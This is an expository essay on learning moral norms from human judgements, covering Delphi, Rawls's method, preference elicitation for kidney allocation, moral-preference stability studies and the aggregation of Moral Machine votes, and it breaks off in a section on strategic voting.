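# Machine Learning of Moral Norms from Human Judgements, and Its Limits in Criminal Justice and Hiring

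## What it means to learn moral norms from people's judgements

Machine learning of moral norms means training a computer system on people's judgements about right and wrong so that it can predict how people would judge a new case. A norm is a rule or expectation, shared to some degree by a group, about how people ought to act. A moral judgement is one person's verdict that an act, choice or treatment is right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable. Courts and employers receive predictions from a related kind of system, which is trained on past decisions about people or on how those people later behaved.

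Delphi is a moral-judgement system developed by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. A user can ask it whether it is wrong to ignore the boss's phone call, adding context such as "outside working hours" or "in the middle of a meeting", and it returns a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) in the United States, so Delphi has learned how those people tend to judge everyday conduct.

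A tool that scores defendants for bail, by contrast, learns from the records of earlier defendants, which give their age, charge, previous arrests, and whether they were rearrested or missed a court date after release. It then gives each new defendant a risk score, which estimates how likely either outcome is. The tool learns which kinds of people tend to reappear in police and court records. Its developers don't ask anyone for moral judgements, so it doesn't learn whether jailing those people is fair.

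### Examples, labels and accuracy

Both systems are built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. For Delphi, an example is a description of a situation, and the label is a verdict from an annotator, the person who supplies labels. For the bail tool, an example is a past defendant, and the label is whether a record shows that the defendant was rearrested. The target variable is the outcome that a model must predict, and the developer chooses it.

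Training works by correction. A model contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters (the language model underneath Delphi has 11 billion), and these determine how much probability it gives to each possible answer. Suppose an annotator has labelled a case "wrong" and the model gives "wrong" a probability of only 0.3. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.20. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the penalty; once the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is down to about 0.51. Over *n* examples, with *x* for the case and *y* for its label, the program tries to make this average small:

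average penalty = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

The parameters have to serve all the examples at once, so the model cannot simply store one answer per case unless it is very large compared with its data. Some models are, and they can do well in training by memorising. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases, keep them out of training, and use them as the test. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the model's answer matches the label:

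accuracy = matching answers ÷ test cases

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers matched people's judgements on 92.8% of 1,000 test cases that were not in its training data.

Such a number can easily be overinterpreted. If 90 of 100 test cases carry the label "wrong", a program that answers "wrong" to everything scores 90%. The test cases also come from the same collection as the training cases, with labels from the same sort of annotator, so the score doesn't show how well the program would match the judgements of other kinds of people. And because the score measures only agreement with the labels, a miss counts as an error even if most people would reject the annotator's label, and a match counts as correct even if the program has reproduced the annotator's prejudice.

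### What people think and what anyone should do

Accuracy answers a descriptive question: does the model predict what people say? Whether anyone should act on the prediction is a normative question, one about what ought to be done. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow from premises that only report what is. An argument from a model's output to an action therefore needs a further premise, and it helps to write it out:

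- Most people like these annotators would call this act wrong.
- One ought not to do what most people like these annotators would call wrong.
- So one ought not to do it.

Labels cannot establish the middle line, however many there are. In the bail case, that line might be that a court ought to detain anyone whose chance of rearrest exceeds 30%. Data on rearrest can show who exceeds that threshold, but not that 30% is the right threshold, or that a chance of rearrest is a good enough reason to lock up somebody awaiting trial.

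The Delphi researchers were careful to release the judgements they collected as a record of what particular annotators think, without endorsing them. When they later wanted to call some of Delphi's answers biased, they had to add a normative premise of their own. They assumed that people of every identity should have every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted any disagreement by the model as evidence of bias. This is a good assumption, but it did not come from the annotators' labels, and could not have, because the researchers were using it to find fault with what the model had learned from those labels.

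Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, holds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgement of some kind. That seems right, and it is why Hume's point does not rule out learning moral norms from people's judgements. But a researcher who records that 93 people in 100 hold that cruelty is wrong has only a fact about those 100 people. To use their view as a moral premise, the researcher needs some reason to trust them on that question.

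### Rules written in and patterns learned

Training on people's verdicts is only one way to build ethics into a machine. Allen, Smit and Wallach aimed to design artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. Their paper *Artificial Morality* (2005) distinguishes top-down approaches, bottom-up approaches and hybrids of the two. In a top-down approach, the designer writes an ethical theory or a list of rules into the software, which uses it to rank the options. In a bottom-up approach, the designer supplies cases or experience, and the system learns a pattern from them.

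Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known example of rules written into a machine. As *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in Philosophy Now states them, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov's ranking of the laws settles a clash between an order and a human life, but not a clash between two people's orders or the choice of whom to save when the robot can reach only one of two people. Wallach (2008) adds that to apply the laws properly, a robot would also need a stock of exceptions, knowledge of human motives, and a way to decide what to do when the context is unclear.

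Real ethical theories work little better as software. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none. Some also cannot be computed, because an action's consequences have no natural stopping point. A designer can let rules give way to one another when they conflict, but must then supply formulas for how much each gives way. The resulting system behaves inoffensively as long as it faces only situations its designers predicted.

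Most of the case for learning rests on these failures. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where "it is wrong to lie" conflicts with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" and neither rule specifies which takes priority. People judge such cases without much trouble, and a large enough set of their judgements shows which consideration tends to win in which circumstances. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. A rulebook would need an exception for saving a child, a limit on that exception, and similar provisions for every other topic.

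Their other argument concerns the designers. Deciding which principles even deserve consideration takes a good deal of moral discretion, and designers need less of it if they collect many people's verdicts on familiar situations instead of writing rules. Jiang and colleagues concede that complete neutrality may be out of reach, which matters more than they suggest. The designers still choose whom to ask, which situations to present, how to word them, and what to do when the answers differ. Such choices produced a crowd that is mostly educated, white and American. Learning from people's verdicts reduces the influence of the designers' moral opinions on any given case, but it also makes their remaining influence harder to see, because sampling decisions, unlike written rules, are usually not on the page for anyone to dispute.

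*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that written rules are preferable where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. If its range of action is narrow enough, its designers can foresee that a patient might refuse medication and program the response directly. Allen and colleagues thought that learning modeled on child development might be the most practicable route, but they worried that the same process is not especially reliable at producing moral human beings.

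In a 2010 text on unmanned systems from the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Colin Allen describes human moral agency as a hybrid. Duties, consequences and dispositions all bear on a decision, none of them is paramount, and people later reflect on their quick reactions in the hope of doing better next time. On this account, a system that only learns people's verdicts has the quick reactions but doesn't reflect on them.

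### Rawls's procedure

The Delphi researchers trace their method to the American political philosopher John Rawls. His first published article was *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, grew out of his doctoral dissertation. In the article, Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests, and he answers with a procedure that looks a lot like a plan for collecting data.

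Rawls begins by defining a competent moral judge. Such a judge needs at least normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and of the facts of the case, a willingness to weigh reasons and allow for his own biases, and the imagination to appraise other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls deliberately leaves out the judge's beliefs about ethics, because if accepting certain principles made someone competent, the agreement of competent judges could not count in favour of those principles. He also rejects defining competence by race or class, since he argues that neither has a known connection with coming to know something.

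He then filters the judgements. A considered judgement, in his sense, meets seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for giving it.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- It concerns an actual conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind, so hypothetical cases are out.
- It follows a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of it.
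- It is stable: competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
- The judge has not reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle, since nobody can test a principle on verdicts that the principle produced.

The philosopher looks in these judgements for what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to verdicts "identical, case by case" with those of the judges. In machine learning terms, this is a model with 100% accuracy on the cases it covers. An explication, like a model, need not describe what caused the verdicts. But it must consist of as few principles as possible, and they must be general, stated in ordinary language, and simple enough for an average person to grasp and use. Most models don't meet these requirements, and a set of eleven billion parameters certainly doesn't.

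Reproducing the verdicts is only the first of Rawls's tests. The principles should also be able to win free acceptance among competent judges after open discussion, and to settle cases on which opinion is still divided. His example is the long-standing problem of punishment. Finally, when a principle conflicts with people's judgements, they should sometimes accept the principle and give up the judgements. People often blame someone for character traits that the person could not have changed by choice. When shown the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, many decide on reflection that it is right and their verdict was a mistake.

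Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as Rawls's framework combined with modern data-gathering. Like Rawls's procedure, it looks for what many people's verdicts on many cases have in common, but it drops most of his conditions on which verdicts count. Annotators do meet one condition, since they have nothing to gain or lose by their answers. But the one-line situations they read are usually hypothetical, and nobody has looked into the facts or heard the other side. Rawls also required stability. Where competent judges split, he counts none of their verdicts as considered judgements, so contested norms, on which a substantial part of the same society disagrees, drop out of the data. He hoped that principles drawn from the settled cases would reach the unsettled ones. A system that uses labels on contested cases is doing something he had ruled out, and it needs its own justification.

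### Reflective equilibrium

Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls turned the last of his tests into a general method, reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. One starts with considered judgements, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whichever seems less credible on reflection when the two conflict. For example, someone who accepts that lying is always wrong but judges that a lie to save a life is permissible can qualify the principle or give up the judgement. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree, though new arguments can upset it.

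Narrow reflective equilibrium only tidies up the judgements a person began with. In the wide form, which Rawls endorsed, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology or economics, and may have to give up any judgement. Supervised learning is closer to the narrow form. It smooths out irregularities in the labels, but it penalizes disagreement with a mistaken label exactly as much as disagreement with a sound one. People have to correct the mistakes by examining the output and changing the data or adding constraints. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that Delphi supplies the bottom-up part of the process and does not complete the top-down part.

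Some criticisms of the method also apply to machines. Richard Brandt objected that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be fiction if the judgements it started from had no credibility. Two careful people can also reach conflicting equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports T. M. Scanlon's reply that they should trace where they diverged and ask which of them chose better there, and that reaching equilibrium conscientiously does not by itself show that one's principles are justified. The same entry cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. This last finding is the most troublesome for anyone who uses judgements as training data. A philosopher who learns of the effect can try to allow for it, but a label does not record which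 question came before it.

Some philosophers practise a public version of reflective equilibrium. They treat the public's verdicts on particular cases as evidence and test their own theories against them, but they may reject a verdict if they have a reason to. A model that predicts these verdicts accurately could still usefully supply part of that evidence, but it could not replace the philosophers' judgement about which verdicts to reject.

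### From question to decision

Between a moral question and a decision about somebody, people make a series of choices, and mistakes travel forward. A badly worded question spoils the labels, for instance, and the accuracy test will not catch it if the test labels are answers to the same question. In rough order, the work goes like this:

1. A researcher asks a person to choose between options and infers what that person values, and how much.
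2. Someone picks a procedure for turning many people's choices into one rule.
3. For larger collections, designers decide what question annotators will see and which annotators will see it.
4. Engineers train a model on the labels.
5. Testers compare the model's verdicts with people's, and then the reasons behind them.
6. Someone decides what to do about cases on which a society is divided, or on which it agrees and is wrong.
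7. A court or an employer adopts a system, typically one trained on records of arrests or hirings, where the developer's target variable takes the place of a moral judgement.
8. A judge or recruiter looks at the output and decides what happens to the person.

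## Fitting a model to one person's moral choices

Most people can say which of two particular patients they would give a hospital's only available kidney, but few can put a number on how much a patient's children should count in that decision. Preference elicitation therefore infers a person's values from many such choices.

Kidney allocation is a common test case for the method. Kidneys are scarce, and patients who don't get a transplant, which typically adds decades of life, may die waiting. In a typical study, a participant reads short descriptions of two invented patients and decides which should get the only kidney. After a few dozen choices, a program can estimate how much weight the participant gives to each feature in the descriptions. Freedman and colleagues proposed in 2020 that kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients, use such weights to break ties. The Moral Machine,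 an online survey about self-driving cars, also used paired choices.

### From choices to weights

The usual way to get from choices to weights is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version for kidney patients, the model assumes that a person gives each patient a priority score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The person tends to choose whoever scores higher, and does so more reliably the wider the gap. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use this form:

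ln [*P*(choose A) ÷ *P*(choose B)] = Σ *wⱼ* × (*Aⱼ* − *Bⱼ*)

Here *j* runs over the features, *wⱼ* is the person's weight on feature *j*, and *Aⱼ* and *Bⱼ* are the two patients' values for that feature. The left side is the log odds of choosing A. It is zero when the person is equally likely to choose either patient, positive when A is more likely, and negative when B is more likely.

Take an invented participant, Ana, and three features:

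| Feature | Ana's weight | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.10 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Dependents | 0.40 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Years waited | 0.15 | 3 | 5 | −2 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | | | −0.3 |

A's extra years of life and B's two dependents cancel out exactly, so B's longer wait makes the model favor B. Log odds of −0.3 correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43, so the model predicts that Ana will choose A about 43% of the time.

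The ratios between the weights work as exchange rates. For Ana, one dependent is worth four extra years of life, because 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4. The overall size of the weights measures how consistent she is. If all three were five times as large, the exchange rates would stay the same, but the log odds would be −1.5 and she would choose A 18% of the time.

A program estimates Ana's weights by logistic regression, which looks for the weights that give the lowest average logarithmic penalty over all her choices. With the weights above, the penalty on this pair is about 0.85 if Ana chooses A and 0.55 if she chooses B.

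Under the model, Ana's answer to a close call like this one is not much more predictable than a coin toss, even if her weights stay fixed. She could therefore choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without having changed how much she values anything.

### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers who fit these models almost always survey each person only once. They recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another, and asked them to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, and the results are based on the 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

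For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a person chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient in eight out of ten showings is 80% stable, so their response instability is 20%. Instability cannot go above 50%.

In each experiment, nearly everybody agreed on three easy pairs out of the six, and answers to these were at least 99% stable. The researchers designed the other three pairs to divide people. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The patients also differ in body weight and in how many hours they could work. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, and their individual answers were 86.4% stable.

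Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs as 10–18%, but their detailed results for the four pairs that actually split opinion range from about 10% to 14%. Individuals varied widely: on a controversial pair, some gave the same answer every time, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the larger experiment never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

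Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. In the larger experiment, a confirmation window followed each choice, and people went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the pair just described. The number of differences between the patients is a poor explanation too, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did. The best predictor of inconsistency was a small gap between the two patients' priority scores, calculated with the weights fitted to each person's own choices.

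The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, but it complicates fitting the model. Close calls show most precisely where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but they are also the answers the person is least likely to repeat.

The weights themselves might also change between sessions. To check, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The gap is surprisingly small, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so were less noisy than the single-session models.

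As a baseline, the researchers invented a decision-maker who always applies a fixed list of rules, and session models fitted to its answers agreed on 88–89% of pairs. They take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that participants change how they decide. But models fitted to the answers of someone with constant weights who wavers on close calls would also fall short of that baseline.

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar but much larger study. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each patient now had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only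 one favoured the other.

The same researchers use the term "model instability" for disagreement between the models fitted to one person's separate sessions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Random wavering around fixed weights would not produce this trend, because it would be as large after a day as after a week. The trend is better evidence that some people's weights change, though the effect is small and the study lasted only days.

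Instability also makes people harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on each kind of instability, which put 153 people in the unstable half on both and 147 in the stable half on both. Models trained on 80% of one person's answers and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers. The gap was then only 5 points, but this model did worse than the personal ones for every group. A system built this way would represent people with firm views better than people who waver, even though wavering over who gets a kidney is hardly a sign of poor moral judgement.

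### What the weights leave out

Counting changed answers doesn't show how people decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewees discussed which patient features should count, then talked through three pairs of patients, two of which came from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments.

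Ana's model assumes that each extra unit of a feature counts the same and that a feature's weight doesn't depend on the other features. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise broke the first assumption. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, unwilling to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. In Ana's model, the second child adds another 0.40. Several interviewees counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

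Other interviewees' answers violated the second assumption. Two thought dependents matter only if the children are young or the patient is. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in a second because the patients in the first pair were closer in other respects. Some ranked the features instead of adding them up. One of them looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. No set of fixed weights reproduces that rule in every case, because in a sum a big enough advantage in dependents can always outweigh an advantage in years.

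A reasonable defence of the simple model is that, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many people picked weighing up the features as the closest to their own, although they could give only rough, relative weights. Boerstler and colleagues used a more flexible model, random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent thresholds and interactions. These matched about 90% of participants' choices. A developer who prefers to keep the Bradley-Terry form can add a term for having any dependents, or one that counts dependents only when the patient is young. The main obstacle is that every extra term takes more answers to estimate, and a session yields only 60.

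The reasons behind a weight are harder to recover. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient might not look after the new kidney. Others did so because they held the patient responsible for past drinking. A model would give both groups a negative weight on alcohol and might predict their choices equally well. If a patient had been sober for ten years, the first group would lose most of their reason to object, but the second would not. The fitted weights would not show this difference if no pair in the survey mentioned recovery.

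Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. One had said that working hours should not matter, but when comparing two patient descriptions began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. In terms of reflective equilibrium, this participant revised a principle to fit a judgement about a case. A survey would have recorded only the choice of patient. However, the explanation someone gives an interviewer may not describe what produced the choice, and twenty people are too few to show how common any of these habits are.

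### Indecision in people and in language models

Instead of questioning people, a developer might ask a large language model to choose, since its training text already includes much moral argument. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* by giving language models the kidney pairs that earlier researchers had given to people. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may behave differently.

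When the choice between two patients was easy, most models chose as most people did. They diverged when one feature favoured one patient and another favoured the other. People generally put a patient's age ahead of drinking habits, for example, while many models put drinking first. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and was seriously ill.

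The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On 14 pairs that differed in age, drinking and dependents, people departed from the most common human choice in 17.3% of answers. Each model answered the whole set 60 times and departed from its own most common choices in only 0.2–6.2% of answers. The human figure includes disagreement between people as well as any inconsistency within individuals, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Dickerson and colleagues reply that anyone who deployed such a system would ask a single model many questions, so the variation in that model's own answers is what matters. This is a good reason not to use one model to represent a population, but it is weaker evidence that the models are unlike any individual person, because some people's answers hardly vary either.

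A model with a narrow spread can still have preferences that are not robust. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the pairs when the researchers removed the record of earlier questions from the conversation, and just as often when they swapped the order of the two descriptions. Neither change altered Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences.

In another version of the task, participants could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used the coin across the whole range of pairs, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with a statement such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" had some effect on a few models, but they still rarely expressed indecision.

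Training on human choices helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues took 132 people's answers to 40 pairs each, trained four smaller models on each person's first 30 answers and tested them on the last ten. With the coin flip included, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The trained models did now flip coins, but they missed more than 75% of the cases in which a person had been undecided, and over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

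A hospital that used Ana's model to allocate kidneys would face a version of this problem. If it always gave the kidney to the patient with the higher score, a 57% preference for B would mean choosing B every time. Ana may be close to indifferent between the two patients, but, as Boerstler and colleagues observe, the patients themselves care who gets the kidney. The hospital could decide close calls by lottery or by waiting time, but Ana's weights don't determine which method to use or how close the scores must be to count as a close call.

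### Which answer should count

Now suppose that Ana's weight for each dependent does change, from 0.40 in the first session to zero by the last. A system could follow her latest answers, on the ground that people are entitled to change their minds. It could also keep to her earlier answers or average the two. Averaging works well if the differences are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if Ana has come to think it unfair to rank childless patients lower, the average of 0.20 represents a view she has never held.

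Keswani and colleagues reply that a system should take account of the change if it came from reflection and ignore it if it came from fatigue, inattention or some other morally arbitrary cause. This is hard to dispute, and it fits Rawls's requirement that a considered judgement follow a careful inquiry, but the two kinds of change are difficult to tell apart.

In the study, participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and saving effort by considering only what mattered most to them. Or they may have started with a complicated view and discovered that most of the details made no difference to them. A developer should trust the early sessions if participants were getting tired, and the late ones if they were working out what they thought. But no method that uses only the answers can distinguish these cases, because two people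 who give the same answers to the same pairs get the same weights, even if one was tired and the other had thought it through.

Response times and the spacing of sessions help somewhat in explaining why people change their answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, the changed answers were slow, which is evidence against inattention, though they could reflect either deliberation or difficulty. In the larger study, people whose answers and models both changed answered faster than those whose answers varied but whose models stayed stable, which may mean that they deliberated less. A session took about 22 minutes and the next was two days later, so ordinary tiredness should have passed in between. A change that lasts is therefore less likely to be due to fatigue, though it could still be due to boredom with the whole exercise. Such evidence can make one explanation more likely than another,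 especially for groups, but it seldom shows why a particular person changed a particular answer. Keswani and colleagues therefore regard the problem as a fundamental limit on learning from choices alone.

Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is good enough where the answers are likely to be clear, or where 80–90% stability is acceptable. For hard cases with grave consequences, they want researchers to ask the same people the same questions at different times. Repeating the questions shows where their answers change, but somebody still has to interpret the changes. The obvious way to do that is to show Ana her conflicting answers and ask her which one she stands by and why.

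This takes more work than a survey, and questioning Ana may change her view, as it did for interviewees who reconsidered whether dependents should count once they had to give reasons. That is a flaw if the aim is to measure a preference she already had. But it is closer to an advantage if the aim is a judgement fit to guide a kidney policy, because patients bear the consequences if her first answer was a whim.

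## Combining many people's choices into one rule

Even if a hospital knew which answers Ana stood by, it would have little reason to base its kidney policy on her weights alone. It would want to ask others too, and many of their weights would differ from hers. Aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision or model. The best-known attempt at aggregation in machine ethics concerns self-driving cars, because a website had already collected tens of millions of choices about them.

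### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose whether it stays on course, killing one group of characters, or swerves, killing another. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types that include a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat.

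Visitors judge 13 dilemmas per session. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test contrasts in gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. The program also varies whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and who dies if the car does nothing. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. That suits a study of many features at once, but it makes it impossible to check, as Boerstler and colleagues did, how often people change their answers.

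In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. They compared pairs of character types and calculated how much more likely respondents were to spare one than the other. The difference in probability was 0.49 for young over old, meaning that respondents spared the young in about three out of four such choices. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the weaker preferences in order: sparing the law-abiding, people of high status, people of healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, then a slight preference for the car to stay on course.

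Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe; the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia; and the Southern consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and stronger in the Southern, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

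These respondents came to the site because they had heard of it, not through sampling, and the number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues suggest that they resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to be early users of driverless cars. That may be true, but pedestrians who are not tech-savvy will also encounter these cars.

### One model per voter, then an average

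Three of the Moral Machine's authors also worked on a way to make decisions with its data. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters.
2. Fit a model to each voter's choices. Theirs has a weight for each of 23 features, and it differs from the Bradley-Terry model mainly in assuming that the randomness in people's choices follows a bell curve.
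3. Average the weights over all *N* voters: *w̄* = (1/*N*) × Σ *wᵢ*.
4. When a new dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The third step saves time. A car with failed brakes has only a fraction of a second to choose, so the system adds up 23 products instead of running 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues intended the system to act only when every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law did not determine the choice.

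They claimed that the result could "arguably" make credible decisions in such cases. One of their arguments, taken from Conitzer and colleagues, is that a combination of many people's moral views may be better than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. But averaging does not correct a prejudice that most voters share.

They also proved a theorem that seems to settle which voting rule to use. If the average model is treated as describing a population of voters, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first under any rule that counts all voters equally, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. This is convenient, but the theorem applies only after the average has replaced the real voters and their disagreements. It gives no reason to think that averaging was a fair way to resolve those disagreements.

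Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average model's choices with the results of a vote among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Both results come from the same fitted models, so the figures show how little averaging changes the outcome, and they would be just as high if the models misrepresented the voters. Some models probably do, because the average voter made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights in each model. In a simulation with only ten features, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few and point to later work that improves each voter's model by using information from the other voters' models.

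### What a minority loses

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) proved in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that under a rule made by averaging, a group that makes up 30% of the population gets its way in fewer than 30% of disputes.

Suppose that only two features matter, so that a person's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, and give every arrow a length of one. A dilemma can also be drawn as an arrow, by subtracting the second option's features from the first's. A person prefers the first option if the dilemma's arrow lies within 90° of their own. If dilemmas point in every direction equally often, two people whose arrows are *θ* degrees apart disagree about a fraction *θ*/180 of the dilemmas.

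Now let 70% of the population share the arrow *a* and 30% share the arrow *d*. The average is 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*, which lies at some smaller angle *φ* from *a*. It departs from the majority's choice in *φ*/180 of all dilemmas, and in each of these the minority gets its way. So:

minority's share of contested cases = *φ* ÷ *θ*

The horizontal axis runs along *a*, which is at (1, 0). If the groups are 90° apart, *d* is (0, 1) and the average is (0.7, 0.3). The average's angle from *a*, *φ*, is arctan(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 23.2°, so the minority prevails in 23.2 ÷ 90, or about 26%, of contested cases. If the groups are 120° apart, *d* is (−0.5, 0.87), the average is (0.55, 0.26) and *φ* is about 25.3°, so the minority prevails in 25.3 ÷ 120, or about 21%, of contested cases.

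| Angle between groups | Share of all cases contested | Angle of average from majority | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |

At 180°, where the groups disagree about everything, the minority never wins. It does worst when it has most to disagree about.

Averaging takes into account how strongly each group prefers its option. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, the minority wins only if the difference between the two options' scores is more than 7/3 times as large under its weights as under the majority's. This sensitivity to strength of preference is also the best defence of averaging. If people voted on each dilemma separately, a 30% minority would lose every contested case, while averaging lets it win those that matter much more to it than to the majority.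 Whether the minority deserves to win a full 30% of contested cases is a normative question that can't be settled by geometry. But averaging gives the minority a smaller share of those cases as the two groups' disagreement grows, which limits its value as a compromise.

Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem persists when opinions vary within each group, as they do in real populations. The 98.2% match on the Moral Machine data also suggests this. With two options, the vote among the models goes to whichever option more of them choose, so the match means that the average model picked the majority's option almost every time.

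The equal lengths also matter because Noothigattu and colleagues' formula averages the weights without rescaling them. In their method, as in Ana's model, larger weights represent more consistent choices, so a voter who answers consistently affects the average more than one who doesn't.

### When voters answer strategically

So far everyone has reported their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the two groups as players in a game. Each group can report any arrow, and it wants the average to be as close as possible to its true arrow.

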